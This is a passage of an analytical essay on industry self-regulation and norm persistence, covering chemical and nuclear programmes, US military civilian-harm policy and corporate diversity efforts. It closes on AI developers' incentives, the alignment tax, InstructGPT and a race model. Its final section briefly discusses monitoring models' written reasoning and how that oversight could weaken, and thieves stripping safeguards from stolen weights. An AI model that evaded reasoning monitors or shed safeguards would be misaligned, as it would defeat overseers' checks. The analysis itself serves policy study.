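The programme had better results in a companion study of serious accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

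This estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, show that members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per hundred plants, compared with 1.12 for other plants. In the model, members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme. Members may well run more dangerous plants, but that figure is almost four times the rate for non-members. The main result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than most researchers use.

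A second estimate raises more doubt. The model predicts a rate of 6.70 without the programme for accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches related to the codes. These are a subset of all accidents, so their rate can't exceed the total of 4.31. The two figures come from separate calculations, and at least one must be badly wrong.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, and estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per hundred plants. Matching can't account for unrecorded differences between the plants, but it also shows a reduction. The programme probably prevented some accidents in its early years, though perhaps far fewer than 69 per cent of them.

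Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents by focusing more on safety. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a firm saved little by releasing less of them. On this account, members carried out the parts of the programme that served their operational ends.

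The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the programme worked only at first, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What outside certification changed

From 2005, the American Chemistry Council required every member to have an independent auditor certify its management system and to renew the certificate every three years. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King mentions a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the council's programme achieve its promise.

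Later studies found little sign that certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from 821 plants owned by members and non-members before and after the change, from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either, though serious accidents are rare enough that this study could have missed a modest improvement.

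The auditors certified how a company managed safety and pollution, not how much it emitted, so a firm with easy targets could pass if its management system was thorough. Li and colleagues' 2014 draft cites studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced their pollution. But those plants had chosen to seek certification, whereas Responsible Care's members had to get certified or leave the association.

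### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was formed on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits self-regulation with a surprising improvement in the safety of American reactors. The utilities were hostages because another accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all. The Price-Anderson Act also requires every operator of a large reactor to contribute if an accident at another operator's plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

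The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years, and grades the plant on what the team finds. It doesn't publish the grades, but its president shows them to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting. The head of a badly run company has to sit among people who could lose their own plants because of problems at his. Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to talk to the inspectors, but it prevents the public from checking either the plants or INPO.

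Executives of the member utilities control the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of twelve chief executives and two presidents from these utilities. A body run by the companies it inspects could easily become lenient, but each company has a strong interest in stopping the others from being careless.

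A poor grade can also cost a utility money, because the industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's assessments when setting premiums. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, names the insurer among the organisations that helped the industry improve.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", can order a reactor to shut down. This power backs up the US nuclear industry's self-regulation through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

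The evidence that INPO itself made reactors safer is weaker in one respect than the evidence on Responsible Care, because every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO and there are no non-members to compare them with. The industry did improve, but the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) attributes this to the utilities' safety culture and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's oversight as well as to INPO.

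The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* (1996) that 76 high-priority safety improvements remained unimplemented across at least 62 plants, including some for issues that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had called "resolved" as early as 1978. POGO was campaigning for stricter oversight, but its complaint is a reason not to assume that the NRC was always vigilant. The NRC's 2026 assessments were more reassuring. They placed no reactor in the lowest three of its five performance categories, the last of which requires a shutdown.

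### Why the programmes differed

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical firms in King and Lenox's sample | Every US utility with a reactor |
| Competition among members | Ordinary commercial competition | Limited by government regulation |
| Cost to others of one member's disaster | Lost reputation, perhaps a stricter law | The same, plus a share of the damages |
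| Inspection | Self-assessment, with peer reviews from 1996 | Regular visits by INPO's teams |
| Penalties | Private pressure | Private pressure, higher premiums, referral to the regulator |
| Regulator | Enforced the law, not the codes | Could inspect a plant and close it |

The two programmes differed in all these ways, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most. Certification offers a partial test, because it added outside inspection to Responsible Care without changing much else. If inspection alone were enough, pollution and accidents at members' plants should have fallen relative to those at other plants. They apparently didn't, which suggests that inspectors must also look at results, or that a bad report must have serious consequences.

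King and Lenox favour penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's performance and have no stake in the outcome. A trade association is poorly suited to imposing penalties itself because its members compete and antitrust law restricts how they may punish each other. Utilities that rarely competed for customers had less reason to suspect that another utility was using a safety complaint to hurt them.

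Self-regulation is also easier to sustain when an industry has few firms. If one of ten firms stops contributing, the others will probably notice and the whole arrangement may collapse, whereas the loss of one firm's contribution among 160 makes little difference to the total.

Both programmes later served as models for other industries. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chair of the White House commission on the disaster said it might recommend an INPO-like body for offshore drilling. Claims Journal reported that he wanted this in addition to strong federal regulation. Such a body would have lacked one of INPO's main sources of influence without a regulator able to act on its reports.

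### Delayed laws and burdened rivals

Critics object that a voluntary programme may persuade legislators to delay a more effective law. Maxwell and colleagues' argument implies that firms want this delay. In the worked example, the public loses nothing, but only because the firms actually remove 80 tonnes. If they free-ride or exaggerate, the public can lose both the law and the improvement.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites research by Michael Givel, who used previously confidential documents from the American Chemistry Council to argue that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was a publicity effort intended to avoid regulation. The evidence that it succeeded is much weaker. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration introduced a new standard for preventing chemical accidents in 1992, three years after the programme began. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues,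 the council recognised that federal regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. The programme may still have delayed or weakened these rules, but nobody can observe the laws that Congress would have passed without it.

Governments can also create voluntary programmes because they are unable to pass a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) models governments that offer firms publicity and technical help for meeting environmental goals because political opposition has made a tax impossible. An observer who saw a weak programme and no tax might wrongly conclude that the programme had prevented the tax.

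Voluntary programmes may also affect how strictly officials enforce existing law. Innes and Sam (2008) suggest that some firms join hoping for fewer inspections. A former member of the chemical association's public advisory panel concluded in *Environmental Ethics* after seven years that self-regulation could do part of what government regulation does but left too much room for abuse. The association abolished the panel in 2000.

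The objection about smaller rivals starts from the possibility that some firms want a stricter law because it would cost their rivals more, as with workers' compensation. Innes and Sam note that these firms may voluntarily reduce their pollution to encourage such a law. A voluntary code can also cost rivals more, without a new law. Responsible Care asked members to audit their suppliers and customers, some of which were probably small firms with no say in the codes, and a certificate costs a small company more in proportion to its sales.

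King and Lenox's results are compatible with such a shift. Non-members, which were mostly smaller, improved faster after the programme began, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to them. The programme could then have protected large firms while smaller ones made more of the cuts. But neither King and Lenox nor Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured what the programme cost small companies or whether it drove any out of business.

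## Whether a norm outlasts the reason it was adopted for

By 2002 federal rules required about as much as Responsible Care, the chemical industry association's programme, so it could no longer do much to prevent regulation. The association kept the programme anyway, and in 2005 began requiring members to get outside certification. A norm can last like this because people have come to value it for its own sake, or because dropping it would be worse for the organisation than keeping it.

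### Valuing a practice for itself

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of the first process in *Leadership in Administration* (1957). To institutionalise something, he wrote, is to "infuse with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". His test was how willingly people would give it up. By this test, the guards on the steelworks' rolling mill are more than a tool if the foremen would object to the owner removing them. The foremen might object because they trained on guarded machines and think of an unguarded one as shoddy work. Their pride is then part of the benefit of the guards, and it doesn't fall when the lawsuits stop.

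People can also become attached to an organisation rather than to its purpose. The American charity that had funded the polio vaccine turned to birth defects in 1958 instead of closing. Its volunteers and staff evidently valued the organisation for more than its original aim. A safety department could likewise survive by finding other work, while the rule it was set up to enforce lapsed.

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described a longer route in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), a collection of case studies covering eleven countries. Their "spiral model" starts with a government that jails or tortures its opponents. When activists abroad publicise this, the government denies that outsiders have any right to judge it. If the pressure continues, especially if it threatens aid or trade, the government makes tactical concessions, such as releasing a few well-known prisoners,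 though it doesn't yet believe in the norm. The concessions give its opponents at home more room to organise, and officials who used to reject the norm start arguing about whether they have broken it. The government may then commit itself by ratifying treaties and changing its laws. In the last phase, police and courts follow the norm out of habit.

A government can stop at any of these phases. A second volume from the same editors, published in 2013, focuses more on governments that commit but never comply, because they can't control their own police or have little to fear from critics. The finding that ratifying human-rights treaties did not generally improve governments' conduct supports this caution about assuming that commitment leads to compliance.

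The middle of the spiral depends on public argument constraining the people who use it. Frank Schimmelfennig (2001) found an example in the European Union's decision to admit the poorer countries of eastern Europe. Several member governments expected to lose money or influence, but they had spent decades describing the Union as a community open to European democracies. They couldn't refuse without contradicting themselves in front of people whose respect they needed. Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment.

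People who give a reason for following a norm commit themselves to it only where that reason applies. A general who tells the public that killing civilians is wrong has to explain himself whenever his troops do it. If he says instead that killing civilians creates insurgents, he has not committed to sparing civilians in a war without insurgents.

### The cost of withdrawing

Even people who don't value a norm may find it hard to abandon. The Thirteenth Amendment is an extreme case, because reversing it would have taken another amendment. Dedicated staff offer weaker protection, but they have jobs to defend and know which decisions to contest. Outside supporters can help too, though they may also change what the organisation does. Selznick showed in an earlier book that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, won over established local farming interests by giving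 them a share in running its programmes. They defended the agency, but they also turned it against some of its own conservation aims.

The earlier model compared the yearly benefit B of a practice with its yearly cost C, and assumed that an organisation could stop for nothing. Let W be the one-off cost of withdrawal, such as a strike or a burst of bad publicity, and let H be the number of years that the decision-maker looks ahead. Leaving aside approval and interest, he keeps a practice that has stopped paying for itself only if

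W > H × (C − B)

Suppose the mill owner's guards bring him 12 a year and cost him 10. Then the courts turn against injured workers, and the benefit falls to 4. The guards now lose him 6 a year, or 12 over two years, so he keeps them only if W is more than 12.

| Years the owner looks ahead | Saving from removing the guards | If W = 8 | If W = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Keeps them | Keeps them |
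| 2 | 12 | Removes them | Keeps them |
| 5 | 30 | Removes them | Removes them |

Short-sighted managers are usually bad for safety, because a precaution costs money now and prevents accidents later. Here, short-sightedness keeps the guards in place, because the owner would pay W at once to remove them and collect the savings over several years. If W is 20 and keeping the guards costs him 6 a year, an owner who never looks more than two years ahead will keep them indefinitely, because he counts only 12 in savings.

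Uncertainty about the future is another reason to keep a norm. Suppose there is an even chance that the courts will change their minds in two years. If they did, the owner would have to spend 8 on new guards. Removing the old ones now therefore carries an extra expected cost of 4, so he keeps them if W is more than 8.

The owner in this example bears W himself. In a large organisation, the person who ends a programme may bear almost none of it, while other people deal with the consequences. A decision-maker may also disagree with his subordinates about B, as happened at the Pentagon in 2025.

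### Protecting civilians in Afghanistan

On 2 July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, issued a directive meant to reduce civilian deaths. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) reports that it gave clearer rules on air support and on searching Afghan houses. His spokesman had said that troops would not fire on buildings where insurgents might be sheltering among civilians, unless Western or allied troops were in imminent danger (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to limit airstrikes in Afghanistan to help reduce civilian deaths*, 2009).

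The official case for restraint was largely operational. In May an air raid on the village of Garani had killed at least 26 civilians. US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the region, judged the strikes lawful but recommended treating the avoidance of civilian casualties as "a fundamental aspect of mission success", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2009). McChrystal told a Senate committee that the war was a struggle for the support of the Afghan people. Commanders and journalists widely believed that each civilian death brought the insurgents new recruits.

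Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, tested that belief with the coalition's own records. These covered 4,077 civilian casualties in 2,118 incidents between January 2009 and March 2010, most of them caused by insurgents. The researchers set out four ways in which a civilian's death might affect later violence:

- Revenge: the victim's relatives and neighbours take up arms, so attacks rise nearby and stay high.
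- Recruitment: anger spreads, so attacks rise in other parts of the country too.
- Information: local people stop telling the side responsible where its enemies are, which helps those enemies for a short time.
- Capacity: troops take more risks with civilians when the target is an important insurgent, so attacks fall for a while after his death.

In a comparison of districts with similar past trends in violence, a typical coalition-caused incident, with two civilian casualties, led to six additional clashes with insurgents over the next six weeks in an average-sized district. The effect was local and lasting, which pointed to revenge. The study found no such long-run effect in Iraq, where other research had found only a short-run effect, consistent with people withholding information.

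Even among districts with similar histories, one where heavy fighting was about to begin would have had both more civilian deaths and more attacks afterwards, so the true effect could be smaller than six. The evidence still supports the commanders' belief about Afghanistan, but the result for Iraq suggests that the benefit of restraint may depend on the war.

Soldiers complained that the rules put them in danger. The Los Angeles Times (2009) reported that Western deaths reached a record that summer, though military spokesmen blamed the arrival of more troops and a push into Taliban areas. It also reported that, by NATO's count, coalition forces had killed 19 civilians since the start of July, compared with 151 in roughly the same period of 2008. Condra and colleagues thought the complaint framed the choice badly, because a soldier who accepts more risk today may face fewer attacks next month.

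When General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010, he promised to review the rules but expected to change little, according to Stars and Stripes' *New clarified rules issued for Afghan fight*. His directive kept civilian protection as the top priority and stressed soldiers' right to defend themselves, RFE/RL reported. It also barred subordinate commanders from tightening the rules without his approval, according to the text released by DVIDS, the US military's media service. This suggests some officers had been stricter than headquarters intended. General John Allen issued another version in November 2011. ISAF (2011), the NATO force he commanded, said it put his "own personal stamp" on the campaign. Three commanders in a row had kept the norm, but the original reason for it still applied because the insurgents were still fighting.

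### The Pentagon's action plan

The Pentagon adopted its most ambitious policy on civilian harm a year after American troops left Afghanistan in August 2021. The United States was no longer fighting a large counterinsurgency, so the norm had outlasted the circumstances that produced the 2009 directive. Officers had brought the lesson home with them, and outside groups kept up the pressure. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* describes how advocates spent years persuading the military that civilian deaths violated commanders' own morals and damaged their missions.

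Congress had already created a legal duty in the defence act for the 2019 budget year, which required a senior civilian official to oversee a policy on civilian casualties (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2026). General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command during President Trump's first term, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the offices dealing with civilian harm began under that administration. The fuller structure came with the action plan of August 2022, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions, and with a later law requiring the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Advisers joined the regional commands to map where civilians lived and worked, and some acted as "red teams" to challenge proposed strikes.

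The plan was still far from routine when the government changed. By February 2025, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the Inspector General. Fourteen Pentagon components had struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and even then it sometimes named only "combatant commands".

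On its first day, the new administration ordered planning for the centre's "disestablishment", according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth regarded the work as a distraction from "lethality". He asked his top commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and ending the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation republished by Defense One. Nine chose the staff cut, which preserved the most. The other two, responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations, rejected all three options and asked to keep everything.

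The commanders' reasons were operational. Central Command warned that cuts would make American strikes less efficient, because troops would misidentify more targets, and claimed that the programme had made its forces "more lethal". The norm's users still found it useful. It was in trouble because the man with the power to end it disagreed with them about what it did, much as the Army's planners and the Fahy Committee had disagreed about whether segregation helped to win wars. Money can't have been the main issue, since the whole effort cost about $80 million a year, a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget.

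Staff numbers fell from just under 200 to around two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had 16 people on the work and said it needed at least nine, but was left with one. The centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). The Army also stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents due to open that October.

The law stayed in force throughout. The Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement to run the centre, and as of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a formal decision. By then the Army had folded the centre into its other policy offices, which one official described to Military.com as "strategic sidelining" in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). In the model's terms, the law put a high W on abolishing the centre and almost none on emptying it. The Inspector General found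 that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with its own policy, which the law requires it to have and follow. Just Security, a legal website, published the blunter view that the Pentagon was breaking the law. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* explains that Congress has no direct way to enforce a statute against an unwilling executive and must rely on its control of money, on hearings and ultimately on impeachment.

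Public commitment did not bind anyone for long. According to ProPublica, several of Trump's nominees for senior defence posts had voiced support for the mission at their confirmation hearings. The Pentagon still says it is committed to its civilian-harm responsibilities, but it sent nobody to the September 2026 meeting of an international group it had helped to found on the subject. Schimmelfennig's governments needed the respect of the people who could point out their inconsistency, whereas Hegseth was speaking mainly to people who approved of the change. He told a gathering of generals and admirals that he wanted no more "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

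The Pentagon later counted 153 civilians killed in the American air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including 120 children, according to Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) in *From Promise to Peril*. They argue that the retreat from earlier procedures has contributed to more civilian casualties. Early reports attributed the Minab strike to outdated intelligence. The lost staff's work included checking targets, but nobody can say whether a full team would have caught this error.

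The deaths gave the programme's defenders a second chance. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy office, which a year earlier had offered options to eliminate or sharply reduce the centre, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff. It said that many were needed to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay compensation. The commanders endorsed the plan, and one defence official told ProPublica that without the commanders the programme would be "dead". The law may also have helped, since it gave the Inspector General and critics in the Senate a standard to hold the Pentagon to. It may help more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress after the November elections (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026).

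### The business case for diversity

Corporate diversity programmes had already outlived one reason for having them before their recent difficulties. American employers created equal-opportunity offices in the 1960s and 1970s largely to satisfy civil rights laws. When the Reagan administration relaxed enforcement in the 1980s, the specialists in those offices kept many of the same measures going by presenting them as a way to manage a changing workforce and make more money. This is a clear case of lock-in by staff. *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (Erin Kelly and Frank Dobbin, 1998) traces the history.

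The new argument was that diverse companies recruit from a larger pool, understand more of their customers and make better decisions. The best-known figures come from the consultancy McKinsey, which reported in 2020 that companies in the top quarter for ethnic diversity among their executives were 36 per cent more likely to have above-average profitability than those in the bottom quarter. Even if that is right, the reason may be that profitable companies find it easier to recruit widely. Jeremiah Green and John Hand (2024) looked for the same relationship among the large American companies in the S&P 500 index and did not find it.

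Georgeac and Rattan examined how companies justify diversity and how the people they hope to recruit react in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires* (2022). They used a machine-learning algorithm to classify the statements of large American companies. According to the Smith School of Business' *The problem with how we talk about diversity*, just over 80 per cent of the Fortune 500 made a business case for diversity, while 1 per cent made a fairness case, calling it the right thing to do.

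Georgeac and Rattan then ran five online experiments with LGBTQ professionals, women looking for jobs in science and technology, and Black students. Participants read a statement from a fictional company and rated how much they would expect to belong there and how much they would want to join. According to Carrier Management (2022), the business case tended to lower both ratings. Participants worried that the company would judge them and their work through their social identity. In *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity*, the researchers concluded that it is best for a company to give no justification for diversity and to present it as needing no more defence than honesty does.

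If this holds outside the laboratory, making the business case reduces the expected profits, because it discourages some of the recruits who are supposed to bring them. But the participants were reacting to a few sentences from fictional companies. Real applicants also consider pay and location, and they may know people who work at the company.

The experiments measured how the argument affects recruits, not how long it sustains a programme. Glyphy's *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working* reports a more relevant finding, that people who believe in the business case are more willing to cut diversity spending when a company's performance falls, as one would expect of a norm resting on B alone. However, the article is a secondary account, and people may support a cut in a survey that they would not make in practice.

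The withdrawals began after June 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The ruling did not cover employers, but it encouraged challenges to their diversity programmes. In the summer of 2024 Tractor Supply, Deere and Harley-Davidson cut back after online campaigns by the activist Robby Starbuck, and Walmart followed in November. Meta and McDonald's announced changes in January 2025, before Trump returned to office. On 21 January he signed an order that ended a 1965 requirement for federal contractors to take affirmative action. The order also required them to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes, with heavy penalties for a false statement. Target scaled back its programme three days later.

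The Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy group, rates large employers each year on their policies towards LGBTQ staff. The number of Fortune 500 companies taking part fell from 377 in its 2025 index to 131 in the 2026 one, a drop of 65 per cent. This shows how many companies no longer wanted a public rating, but some of them may have kept the policies. For years companies had gained approval by overstating what they did, but now they could avoid trouble by keeping policies without publicising them.

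The effect on employees also depends on what a company cuts. Kalev and colleagues found little benefit from diversity training and the largest gains where someone was responsible for results. A company may therefore lose almost nothing by cancelling its training, but if it dismisses its diversity staff, it loses what seems to have worked best.

The timing suggests that companies were not responding to news about profits. Doubts about McKinsey's figures had been public for months before the rush of early 2025, which coincided with a change in legal and political risk. In the model, that change raised C. If legal risk adds 5 a year to the losses of a programme already losing 6 a year, the two-year loss rises from 12 to 22, and a W of 15 is no longer enough to protect the programme. For some firms W became negative, because withdrawing won them favour with the government.

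The mechanisms that could have kept diversity programmes in place were weak or worked against them. Companies employed diversity specialists, but executives could dismiss them. Affirmative action for federal contractors rested on a president's order, which another president could revoke. The ban on discrimination at work remained in force, but opponents now used it against the programmes it had helped to create. Outside supporters could still influence the outcome where they had a vote. In January 2025, more than 98 per cent of the votes cast at Costco's annual meeting went against a proposal to report on the risks of its diversity programme. Costco's board had defended the programme partly on business grounds.

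### Whether operational arguments make norms fragile

People who distrust operational arguments can point to both reversals. Someone who defends a norm because it works accepts that it should go if it stops working, and invites opponents to dispute the figures. Hegseth could attack civilian protection as an obstacle to winning wars because its supporters had defended it as a way to win them. A moral argument would have forced him to say that civilian deaths didn't matter, which is harder to say in public.

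But he might not have had to say it, because he could have called the moral argument "woke", as he did the programme itself. It was the operational argument that brought every combatant command to the programme's defence. That argument failed in 2025 but may yet partly succeed.

The diversity record can't show whether programmes last longer when companies justify them by fairness rather than business benefits, because too few companies made a fairness case. In Georgeac and Rattan's first study, only about four of the 410 companies, or 1 per cent, did so. Even if all four kept their programmes, the sample would be too small, and companies willing to make a fairness case were probably more committed to begin with.

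The comparison also leaves out norms that were proposed but never adopted. Moral argument alone had not integrated the Army before Korea, and Ridgway's request might have failed if he had relied on it. In a hypothetical case, a norm that has a one in two chance of adoption and then lasts ten years gives five years of protection on average, while one that has a one in twenty chance and would last forty years gives two. Anyone who calls operational arguments self-defeating has to claim that the real numbers favour the longer-lasting norm.

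Supporters can also combine the arguments, as the advocates who won over the Pentagon did, and use the years when a norm serves operational ends to make it hard to reverse later. The action plan had less than three such years, and hiring took up much of that time. The Army's integration also rested on operational arguments, but it survived the end of the Korean War. Hegseth could undo the action plan by no longer filling posts, while restoring segregation after the Black units had closed would have required sorting the whole Army by race again.

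## What the theories predict for AI developers

A frontier developer can loosen its safety framework by publishing a new version, which takes far less work than resegregating the Army would have. Because the framework is so easy to loosen, a safety measure should last mainly where it burdens the developer little or brings it some benefit.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers call this cost the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend, compared with building an unaligned one. Alignment may require more money, staff time or computing power, or make the system perform worse. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version.

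Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, describes three burdens of aligning an AI system. A performance tax makes the model worse at some tasks. A development tax is what the company spends on researchers, computing and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax delays the finished product. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly divides competition between AI systems into performance, cost and date. Which tax matters most depends on the market. A company with plenty of money and a rival two months behind it would probably rather hire fifty more safety researchers than delay its product by two months.

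The tax is negative when safety work improves the product by more than it costs. The railways' air brakes are an older example.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The best-documented negative tax in AI comes from OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it often continued the text of a request instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model trained to follow requests. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The team used the rankings to train a second model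 to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and finally trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-3 in 41 per cent. Training the largest InstructGPT took an extra 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

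At first, the new training also made the model worse at translating French into English, at two tests of answering questions about a passage, and at a test of choosing a sensible ending for a description. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training material back in reversed most of these losses. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still did worse on the other three tests. Ouyang and colleagues were pleased to have kept the losses small, because they thought developers might not adopt a technique that reduced performance too much.

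Training the model to follow instructions was useful enough to justify its cost, but following instructions is only part of safety. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but about as much without that instruction. When asked for toxic text, it produced far more than GPT-3 did. A model that is better at doing what users want is also more useful to users who want something harmful, so developers had to deal with misuse separately.

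Training on human feedback spread quickly, though no law required it. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to the InstructGPT paper, pointed out that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested in the method. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT later in 2022, and it became a standard step in building chatbots. Developers have since added other kinds of training, but they still have a commercial reason to make models follow instructions. Writing for OpenAI in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki distinguished value alignment from goal alignment, which he defined as whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal set for it. He called research on goal alignment "extremely practically relevant". Customers notice when a model ignores their instructions, but they would find it much harder to tell what values a model has when it follows them.

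Safety work that improved products in 2022 may not keep improving them. Developers now monitor some models by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that this monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out. If models with unreadable reasoning also prove more capable, a developer that insists on readable reasoning will have a worse product.

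### Who benefits from each measure

Safety measures differ in how much of their benefit goes to the company that pays for them.

| Measure | Who benefits most | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft | The developer | Security staff, less convenient research |
| Controlling agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves | The developer and its customers | Engineering time, slower agents |
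| Filters against misuse | Potential victims, and some customers | Refusals of legitimate requests |
| External audit | Outsiders who rely on the developer's claims | Staff time, risk to trade secrets |
| Delay or pause | Everyone exposed to the risk | Lost sales, a smaller lead |

An AI developer would want to protect its model's weights even if the model were harmless, because a thief who copied them would get a product that may have cost billions of dollars to develop. But the thief might also remove the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The developer has less reason to count that harm, just as an employer who paid little for injuries could ignore them when deciding whether to buy a machine guard. The developer will therefore probably protect the weights well, but not as well as the public would want.

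Customers want agents that stay within their instructions, because an agent that deletes the wrong files is a bad product. They benefit less consistently from misuse filters. A bank doesn't want its chatbot to help fraudsters, but it gains little from a filter on questions about virology, and such a filter may delay a vaccine researcher's work by an afternoon.

An audit may also help a developer prove that it keeps its promises. But the auditor may need to see how the company trains its models, which is what its competitors most want to know. A delay is even harder to justify commercially, because it could reduce the risk for everyone, including rivals, who can keep working in the meantime.

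### How competition raises the cost of delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in November 2026 that even a six-week delay is substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e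 = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team. If Δ is greater than e, it chooses complete safety.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would leave it with less than a one in five chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the second team, so overtaking gains it nothing. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. When the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

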